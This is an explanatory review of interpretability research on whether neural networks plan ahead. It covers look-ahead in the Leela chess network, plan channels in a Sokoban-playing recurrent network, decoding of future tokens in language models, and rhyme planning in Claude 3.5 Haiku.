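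Sandmann and colleagues extended the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. Their method stops the computation early and passes the unfinished activations to the network's normal output stage to find out which move it would choose at that point. Leela rescales its activations within every layer, so they kept the later rescaling steps and set everything else that the later layers add to zero.

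These readouts play increasingly good chess at later layers, which suggests they are meaningful even though the output stage never learned to work with unfinished activations. In a tournament between them, the policy read after the first layer (layer 0 in Sandmann and colleagues' numbering) was rated 609. The rating rose to 1117 after layer 11, 1356 after layer 12 and 1670 after layer 13, and the full network reached 2268.

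The ranking of moves changes greatly across the layers, even as playing strength improves. Up to about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the legal moves has little in common with the final ranking. In GPT-2 language models, by contrast, the ranking of possible next words gets closer to the final one almost steadily from layer to layer. Readouts from Leela's intermediate layers also solve some puzzles that the full network gets wrong.

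Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles and collected 8,648 of them from the Lichess database. In each puzzle, the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They filtered for difficulty much as Jenner and colleagues had. They also required the full network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the solution, so it would have continued correctly once given the first move.

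### A winning move that disappears

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. According to the chess program Stockfish, every other move leaves Black behind by the equivalent of more than four pawns. The table shows the probability of the queen capture across the layers and, for comparison, that of the knight sacrifice on g6 in a puzzle the network solves.

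| Policy read after | Knight to g6 (solved) | Queen takes f1 (forgotten) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.5% | 45.7% |
| Layer 4 | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| Layer 8 | 10.8% | 51.8% |
| Layer 11 | 35.3% | 60.3% |
| Layer 12 | 53.1% | 88.3% |
| Layer 13 | 33.2% | 30.6% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 70.7% | 5.8% |

The queen capture ranks first after a single layer, but this is little evidence of look-ahead, because a crude preference for captures would be enough to produce the ranking. Nearly all the remaining probability after that layer is on three other queen captures, all of which lose.

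At layer 12, which contains L12H12, the probability of the winning capture rises from 60% to 88%, while that of the main losing capture, on h2, falls from 23% to 3%. The last two layers then undo this, and the network's top two choices become losing queen retreats, to c8 (37%) and to d7.

Leela also has a separate output that estimates who will win. It gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and a 0.3% chance after the retreat to c8. The network therefore correctly evaluates the position as winning once the capture has been played, yet it gives the capture itself a probability of only 5.8%. Look-ahead still has some effect on that probability, since cutting the single link in L12H12 lowers it to 1.0%.

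### The same evidence in failed puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three original experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. By their criterion, which compares this square with randomly chosen ones, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test. Cutting the link in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, the same proportion Jenner and colleagues reported for solved puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on a new set of 23,601 solved puzzles.

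The look-ahead mechanism therefore runs in puzzles that the network fails, but it may not be the reason the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer. As the queen capture shows, a preference for captures can also put the correct move first. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether look-ahead was responsible on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which it was present and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other entries instead. When they also cut the matching link in a layer-13 head that partly duplicates L12H12, the figure rose to 44.4%.

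These percentages are lower bounds, because the information can travel by other routes. In at least a large minority of these puzzles, then, the network needed look-ahead to reach a solution that it later dropped. For the rest, the experiment does not show whether look-ahead or simpler preferences had put the move first. In more than half of all the forgotten puzzles, the correct move had already lost first place before the final layer.

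### Steering away from safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the last layers favour safe moves over winning ones. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. They also scored the moves favoured at each layer with the hand-written evaluation rules of an old version of Stockfish. In ordinary games, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

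They tested the explanation by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations. Using ordinary game positions, they calculated the direction in layer 13 that would make the network choose moves that do more to reduce the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way at all 64 squares. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separately collected forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting.

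Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Together with the 519 gains, these percentages imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, or about two in five of the network's failures.

The steering result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Winning moves in puzzles are mostly aggressive, so pushing the network towards aggression should help it solve them whatever caused the original failure. Steering also solved some puzzles that no layer had solved, which is consistent with a general benefit from aggression because there was no earlier solution to recover. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety measures only mark captures, checks and similar moves. This explained part of the effect, but three of the four measures steered the network better than their overlap with such moves would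 predict. They also found that when they steered at layer 2, about three-quarters of the gain in recovered puzzles arose in the final layer, which suggests that steering weakens whatever suppresses the solution there.

The network's training targets do not seem to explain the forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that had supplied those targets on every forgotten puzzle, and it chose the correct move in 99.4% of them, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The late layers also help on other puzzles. On the puzzles the network solves, the policy read just before the final layer ranks the correct move first only 76.7% of the time. The preference for safe moves probably helps in most games and hurts in the rare positions where a startling move wins. Leela's normal search corrects most of these errors, and with a budget of 2,048 positions the complete program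 solves 99.1% of the forgotten puzzles.

### What look-ahead explains about Leela's moves

Follow-up work has confirmed the central claim by Jenner and colleagues that Leela's network stores information about later moves and that this information affects its current move. However, all the interventions were done on versions of a single trained network. Cruz used the version that Jenner and colleagues had adjusted to ignore earlier positions in the game, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined, but did not test those networks for look-ahead.

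The claim is now narrower in two ways. First, the known mechanism matters mainly in certain tactical patterns, above all when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. This fits the original paper, which claimed look-ahead only for some positions. Second, the forgotten puzzles show that look-ahead is one influence on the network's output, and that later layers can outweigh it even when the network has found the winning line. This is less expected, because Jenner and colleagues called the representations of future moves "crucial" for the output.

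The algorithm is still largely unknown. L12H12 delivers information about the third move, but nobody has explained how the network finds that move. Any real calculation has to account for the opponent's reply, which makes the evidence about it especially puzzling. Probes can predict the reply, yet overwriting its landing square has little effect unless that square is also the target of one of the player's own moves. Researchers have a more complete account of a planning algorithm in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

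None of the three chess studies replaced a stored future move with a different, specific one to test whether the network's first move changed to suit it. That experiment would be closer to the Othello edits, and such a change would be much harder to explain as the recognition of a familiar pattern.

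## Sokoban: from signs of planning to a partial mechanism

Researchers have worked out a good part of the algorithm that one network, much smaller than Leela's, uses to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The first evidence that this kind of network plans came in 2019 and was only behavioural. Later studies found the plan in the network's activations, changed it, and traced how the network builds it.

### A game in which mistakes are permanent

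In Sokoban, a player must push every box in a walled grid onto a target. Stepping towards a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box pushed into the wrong corridor can block it. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and simple rules such as "push the nearest box onto the nearest target" often fail. The standard levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

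In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 such levels. It learned only from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each step. They gave it no model of the game and no procedure for trying out moves in advance. Their design, called DRC, is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one step of the game to the next. Most later work has studied the version with three layers, which run three times per step.

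This network solved 99% of test levels. A large non-recurrent network, a ResNet, solved 96%, and three designs with a built-in planning structure solved between 56% and 84%. The DRC network trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes.

The most suggestive result was that extra computation improved the network's performance. Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the unchanged board. These "thinking steps" raised its success on a harder set of levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

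Guez and colleagues called their approach "behaviourist". They tested whether the network could cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make use of extra time, as a planner should. It did all three, but other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. For example, each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring squares, so extra steps might simply give information about distant walls and boxes time to reach the player's square. Learned rules of thumb could then use that information without any plan.

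### A plan written on the squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC network they had trained. They guessed that the network would store the plan as two labels on each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never".

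The researchers trained linear probes to predict each label from a single layer's 32 activations at that square. Most squares have the label "never", which makes plain accuracy misleading, so they used the F1 score. It combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it detects, and runs from 0 to 1. For the four push directions, probes on the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93. Probes given only the contents of the square scored 0.31 for "right" and 0 for the other directions. When both kinds of probe also received the eight surrounding squares, the activation probes scored 0.93 to 0.94 and the board probes scored 0.40 to 0.42. The board probes are a fairly weak baseline, because nine squares of the board don't include the location of a distant target.

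Bush and colleagues also tested the rival idea that the network stores a list of actions, such as "left in one step, up in two". Probes predicted these actions only slightly better from a whole layer's activations than from the raw board. The plan therefore seems to be organised by place rather than by time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a similar plan in another DRC network, using probes partly adapted from those of Bush and colleagues. On a set of hard levels, their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 0.86. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

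### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these labels, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route, which the network takes by default, and a long one. They designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to get 200. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route, and added the direction for the long route's first move to the activations at the start of that route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

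| What the edit reroutes | Success by layer | Random directions of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's walk | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In another set of levels, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. The network failed all 200 levels when it had no extra thinking steps, but solved the vast majority when it did. Bush and colleagues then added the label for "the player will step into this corridor" without giving the network extra steps. In many cases the network now moved the first box out of the way and solved the level, although the edit worked much better in the second layer than in the third.

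The chess studies lack this kind of experiment. The edit inserted a specific future step, and the network's earlier moves changed to make that step possible. This comes close to the strict definition of planning used for language models.

Edits were less reliable on ordinary hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the stored push direction on one square at a time, and the box moved as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box. For the player's direction, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. Player edits probably worked more often in the hand-made levels because the only choice there was where to walk and the edits covered a whole route. In ordinary levels, the player's path mostly follows from the plan for the boxes. After the edits stopped, the network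 usually formed a better plan and followed it.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The 2024 study also suggests why thinking steps help. Over the first few steps of a level, the plan the probe decodes becomes longer and more accurate. Six thinking steps raised success on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, close to the original result. In the levels that became solvable, the network had previously pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

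The network also gains time without help. It sometimes "paces", moving the player in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. Every step costs a small penalty, so pacing looks like a mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 such cycles and found several signs that they serve to extend the computation:

- Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was least complete.
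- On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without one. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them.
- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the experimenters replaced a cycle with the same number of idle steps, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

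Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network did nothing instead of pacing, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed about the same. They acknowledge that some cycles are probably still accidents.

### How a path grows along a corridor

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) went further and explained much of how the network from the 2024 study builds its plan. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by hand and found that many can be read directly, without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high value on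 a square means that a box there will go right.

They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which store future movements of the boxes or the player, or combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, while long-term channels cover roughly steps ten to fifty. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened.

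To test this classification, they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels.

The network updates each square using the values on that square and its eight neighbours. It applies the same table of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board, so a rule learned for one square works on all of them. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has to learn its local rules separately for each line.

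An eight-square corridor running left to right shows how kernels build a path. The player is on square 1, a box is on square 2 and the target is square 8. The player has to push the box right from each of squares 2 to 7, so the finished plan needs a high "right" value on all six. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board first mark the box's square and the square just before the target. "Plan extension kernels" then extend the plan from both ends. One copies "right" to the next square along, and the other copies it to the square before.

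| | 1 (player) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | → | | | | | → | |
| After one round | | → | → | | | → | → | |
| After two rounds | | → | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two halves of the path meet after two rounds, whereas extending it from the box alone would take five. Negative contributions around the box and the target keep the path from extending onto squares 1 and 8. The values build up more gradually in the real network, but the network has nine rounds of computation per game step.

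Bush and colleagues had already described this two-ended search after using probes to watch plans form. The kernels show how the network carries it out. They also encode where a box ends up after each push, which is part of a model of the game, although nobody gave the network the rules.

The network then turns its plan for the box into a move. Channels for the player copy the box's path, shifted back by one square because the player has to stand behind the box to push it. Other channels pick out the direction stored on the player's current square and spread it over the whole board, where the final layers use it as the next move. After the player moves, the new picture of the board erases the completed step from the plan.

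### Dead ends and competing routes

Now suppose that the corridor ends in a wall after square 8, and that the target is at the bottom of a side passage leading down from square 5. There is enough floor around square 5 for the player to get behind the box and push it down. In simplified form, the network finds the route like this:

1. The "right" path grows from the box past square 5 and on to square 8. It goes straight on because the kernels that continue a path have larger weights than those that turn it.
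2. The wall produces a negative "right" value at the end of the corridor.
3. The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value travels back through squares 7 and 6 to square 5.
4. On square 5, "right" had been suppressing "down". As "right" weakens, "down" grows and joins the path coming up from the target.

The fourth step depends on what Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally disappears within a few steps. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

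The researchers tested the pruning on 512 levels. They found moments when part of a plan lost more than half its strength just after the value at a neighbouring square had turned negative, then made that value positive. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to the winner-takes-all mechanism, which also weakens short-term plans.

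The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, meaning that it does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the one with the highest value. The study had found no stored values for competing plans. The later paper's account of the mechanism revises this conclusion. It shows that partial routes do compete, and that the strength of a route's activations partly serves as its value.

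However, that strength does not measure how good a route is. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished paths of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, and the network took the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter one. The network normally takes short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares their lengths.

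The explanation also led to a successful repair. The network fails on very large boards, and the plan fades in the path channels as it gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2, which raised the largest zigzag levels the network could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. A larger increase could leave the plan stuck in a loop. The repair is some of the best evidence that the explanation is right, because it followed from the explanation and worked on boards far larger than any in training.

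### How much remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues say they "partially reverse-engineer" the network, and they could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels. When they predicted each channel's values from the contents of the board and the network's later moves, the predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.66 for box channels and 0.51 for player channels. They consider these figures lower bounds because their simple method ignores gradual changes and rejected plans, but the labels clearly don't capture everything the channels do.

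Some behaviour also has no explanation yet. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the account doesn't predict when these switches happen. A small change that should not matter, such as moving the player by one square, can make the network choose a different and sometimes worse plan.

Reading the channels directly works better than using probes, but the improvement is smaller than the paper's discussion suggests. Edits to the box channels changed the player's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits based on the earlier probe, and the margins of error overlap. For the player's channels, the success rate rose much more, from 20.7% to 53.2%.

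The same researchers looked for the mechanism in four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the main network. All four had similar extension kernels, and most of the networks had the winner-takes-all pattern. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but this was not an independent replication.

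A wider group of researchers has produced evidence for a stored plan than for the mechanism. Bush and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, trained their own network, but their team overlaps with Taufeeque's because Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI co-wrote their paper and both papers led by Taufeeque. A later study, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), trained new Sokoban networks with a design inspired by DRC. Its best recurrent network had four layers and did better than the best non-recurrent one, which had eight. This result is consistent with the network developing a plan over several steps, but the study did not test the path channels or their kernels.

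In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also read a plan from a ResNet, with an F1 score of 0.845. A ResNet has no memory between steps, so it has to rebuild the plan each time and can't improve it by waiting. Nobody has shown that it builds the plan with the same kind of kernels.

### Why this claim grew stronger

The first claim, by Guez and colleagues, was only that their network behaved like a planner. They left open how it worked internally, so later studies could add to the claim without contradicting it. A claim that the network used a particular search algorithm would have been easier to prove wrong.

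The network was also unusually easy to study. It has only 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than the Leela network. Unlike a language model's activations, its activations keep the layout of a board, so researchers knew where to look for information about a square and could read a path almost directly from the grid.

Sokoban helped because its rules are exact and anyone can design levels to distinguish between two explanations. The levels with two routes, the blocked corridors and the giant zigzags were all tests of this kind. Comparable tests are harder to design for a language model's map of the world.

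Finally, each team could build on the last. Guez and colleagues released their levels, which all the later DRC studies used, and the 2024 study released its trained network, which the 2025 paper studied. Researchers could therefore move from observing behaviour to decoding a plan, then to making edits, and then to examining the weights.

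## Reading future words from a language model's activations

In Sokoban, researchers found a stored plan and then showed that changing it changed the network's earlier moves. The first studies of this kind on language models mostly did only the decoding step, showing that a model's present activations contain information about text it has not yet written. Some researchers called this planning. Later work suggests that much of this information is a by-product of predicting the next word. When researchers replaced the relevant activations in one task, the feature of the later text they were testing usually stayed the same.

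### Four tokens from one set of activations

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produce them one at a time. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much the activations at a single token reveal about the tokens beyond the next one. They studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, GPT-J should continue "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they asked whether one layer's activations at "in" already contain information about "York" and "City" as well as "New".

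Two of Pal and colleagues' methods were linear probes. The others copied the activations at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to hear more about something, to see whether GPT-J would then write "New York City". The most successful version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten artificial tokens, tuned to bring out as much of the later text as possible. With activations from a middle layer, this learned prompt matched GPT-J's own second token more than 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the linear probes at the same layer and 20.1% for a simple table of which tokens tend to follow which. For the fourth token, the learned prompt's accuracy was still 46.9%, while the linear probes' fell to about 15%.

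The learned prompt's scores overstate what the copied activations contain, because this method also received the correct tokens in between. To predict "City", GPT-J had both the copied activations and the words "New York", which make "City" an easy guess. Ready-made prompts that also received the correct tokens reached 36.5% on the fourth token. The linear probes did not receive them, so their decline is a better guide to how quickly the information fades, although they may miss information encoded nonlinearly.

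Pal and colleagues also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Within that sample, the learned prompt's accuracy on the second token was 26% when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% when that confidence was above 90%, so later text was easiest to decode where it was most predictable. Names of several tokens do not explain the result, since accuracy on them was similar or slightly lower. Pal and colleagues did not describe any of this as planning.

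### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, made a larger claim. They trained small nonlinear probes on a model's activations for a prompt, before it had written any of its answer, to predict six properties of the complete answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that a story would introduce
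- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the truth

The probes did better than random guessing on the last four properties, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the true values. The probes also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less accurately. Within a family of models, probes scored better on larger models. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions.

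Dong and colleagues define "response planning" as the success of such a probe, so these results show planning by their definition. Hanna and Ameisen note that Pochinkov made a similar inference in 2025 after decoding the topic of a paragraph a model was about to begin.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for these tasks. A question's wording is a good clue to the length of its answer, and harder math problems usually need more steps. A model may also work out the answer to a multiple-choice question while processing it. A classifier given only the prompt text would show how much of each score comes from such clues.

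Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at points throughout an answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an initial outline, followed by local word-by-word writing and then a return to the plan. But they had trained the probes on activations from the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model stores the same information differently once it starts writing.

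### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A language model is trained to predict the next token, but its activations also help with later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations. In pre-caching, the model prepares information for later use, as Othello networks also do. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

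Pre-caching is possible because a transformer can read the activations from earlier tokens. If they improve a later prediction, training strengthens the computation that produced them. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at token j, and let θᵢ be the network's settings as it uses them at token i. Training adjusts the settings according to the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i reward computation at token i for helping the prediction made at that token, while those with j > i reward it for helping later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained a model without the j > i terms, which they called myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier activations, but training never shapes those activations for later use, so it can only leave breadcrumbs. They used the difference between its error and a normally trained model's error, called the myopia gap, to measure how much pre-caching helps.

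They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each step n, a small two-layer transformer received a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which was either 0 or 1, and had to output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

When the switch is off, the answer is the current number. When it is on, the answer is a sum of ten sines, which is hard for such a small network to compute all at once. Computing one sine at each step and storing it for later is much easier, although the sine of xₙ does not help with the answer at step n.

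The normally trained models did this with errors between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, little or no better than always answering zero. The normally trained models learned to store the sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which meant about 90% of the sines were never needed.

On ordinary text, the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 from scratch. The error here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The last column shows this error converted back into a typical probability.

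| Model | Error | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 0.5% |

The myopic model gets 94% of the benefit of reading earlier tokens, since (5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28) = 0.94. Breadcrumbs are therefore enough for most of this small model's use of context. The normal model also loses little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones. Wu and colleagues trained another model to focus on the next token alone, using earlier activations from the normal model, and its error was only 0.02 lower than the normal model's.

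Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the myopia gap grew with size. They suggest that larger models are capable of "planning for the future" in a way that small ones are not. However, they started these runs from normally trained models, because training the larger ones from scratch would have needed more data. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how hard it is for a model that already relies on pre-caching to adjust.

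Pre-caching is also a weaker notion than planning. In the sine task, the model stores a fact about a number it has already seen, which does not require it to represent a future output.

### Tracing features back to their training signal

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* applies the analysis to individual features instead of whole models. Besides direct learning and pre-caching, it considers circuit sharing, in which the model reuses one mechanism at every token.

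The study's Othello result comes from a normally trained network, not a myopic one. The researchers repeated its training run exactly and measured how much each part of the training signal pushed the activations towards their final representation of the board. For discs that don't affect which moves are legal next, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching contributed a little, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 3.05 in the study's units. Circuit sharing probably contributed more, with a 95% interval of 2.93 to 9.91. The network may therefore store these discs largely because it reuses the same circuits, and only partly because the discs will matter later.

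Myopic training hurt performance more in other experiments. In one toy task, the model had to find which token most often followed the letter "A". This requires first marking each token that comes after an "A" and then counting the marked tokens. The first step has no immediate value, and myopic models never learned the task.

On simple children's stories, very small myopic models had an average error of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal ones. The gap of 0.76 is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, a much larger model, so size alone does not determine how much pre-caching matters. The simpler text and shorter training may have contributed. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well on the myopic models as on the normal ones, which suggests that basic syntax does not depend on pre-caching. However, a feature that tracked how far into the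 story a token was did depend on pre-caching.

The test most relevant to *Future Lens* used Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers switched off each of about 14,500 features in turn and divided its effect on predictions of later tokens by its effect on the prediction of the next token. A high ratio suggests pre-caching. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, much as Pal and colleagues had, and checked which features the maps relied on. Features with high ratios tended to contribute less to the maps than features that mainly affected the next token.

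The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that look-ahead does not come from "implicit planning". The first conclusion is reasonable, although the evidence is a correlation in one finished model, whose training they could not retrace. The second is too strong, because planning can also produce breadcrumbs. A model that chooses "an" over "a" because it is about to write "accountant" is using a future word to predict the next one, and myopic training would reward that too.

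### A predictable future without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen's objection that a predictable output need not be planned also applies to probes. Suppose their model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has just written 2 and stores this number in its activations. A probe can predict the output three steps later, 8, by adding 6 to the stored number. The probe would be right every time, even though the model only needs to add 2 to the last number at each step and its activations need not contain 8 yet.

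Changing the stored number would not show whether the model is planning, either. If an experimenter changed the 2 to 10, the model would write 12, 14 and 16. The edit would alter the output three steps later, but only by altering each step on the way. Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning exclude this case, because the model need not represent the later output.

They tested the objection on the story task from Dong and colleagues, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and adds a sentence with a new animal. They kept the stories for which the model chose one of the four most common animals and trained probes to predict which animal it would be. On Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes had F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. Probes on two Qwen-3 models scored near 0.6, and those on the other models scored below 0.5. The original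 result therefore held up in Llama-3, and less consistently in other models.

Next, they took pairs of prompts that led to different animals. At the last token of one prompt, they overwrote the activations in every layer with those from the other. If these activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested. In most cases, the animal did not change. Some of the changes may not reflect information about animals, because overwriting the activations also forces the model to begin its sentence with the other prompt's first word.

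The probes may instead have picked up something about the story that makes certain animals likely, such as a forest setting. The patch left the original first sentence in place, so the model could still use that setting to choose an animal. For the same reason, the experiment shows only that the activations at the last token do not determine the choice, since the model could also have stored a choice at earlier tokens. Llama-3 responded to the patch more often than the other models, so a small effect in that model remains possible.

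Hanna and Ameisen add that the wording before each animal is not very specific to that animal. In one sentence, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious. Dong and colleagues had left open whether the information they decoded influences the answer.

### What decoding the future supports

Some applications only require decoding later text, whether or not the model has a plan. For example, Dong and colleagues suggest using their probes to allocate computing resources according to the expected length of an answer, or to flag answers that are likely to be wrong.

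The decoding results support the narrower claim that a model's present activations contain information that helps predict later text. In small models, most of that information's predictive value seems to come from features that also help predict the next token. *Future Lens* made a similar claim, which still stands, although its highest scores come partly from the extra tokens supplied to the model. The planning claim by Dong and colleagues lacks support in the story task, and the patching experiment did not test their other five properties.

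Of those five, the multiple-choice task is a more promising place to look for a plan. The explanation comes before the answer and has to lead to it, so a model that had already chosen an option would need to write an explanation that fits that option. Researchers could test for planning directly by changing the stored option and checking whether the explanation changes to match.

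## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning in language models because researchers know in advance where a plan would take effect and roughly what it would contain. The second line must end on a word with a particular sound, and the words before it must lead there sensibly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, picks possible rhymes before it starts the line and writes towards one of them. Later studies have looked for the same behaviour in open models, whose weights anyone can download. An early edit can change the rhyme in many of these models, but only a few store the rhyme in the same place as Haiku. Evidence is mixed on whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme.

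### A couplet about a carrot

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku could have improvised this line, choosing each word to fit the words before it and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could have planned the line by choosing "rabbit" first and then the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation.

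"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examined Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, whose 30 million features could each contribute to all later layers. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph showing which features strengthened which others on the way to the output. The graph describes the transcoder's imperfect copy of Haiku, so they used it only to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing features in Haiku itself.

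In the graph, the word "rabbit" traced back to the line break between the two lines. There, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These fed features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit".

To find out where the features mattered, Lindsey and colleagues tested one token position at a time. At each position, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", taken from another poem. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the line break.

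The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit".

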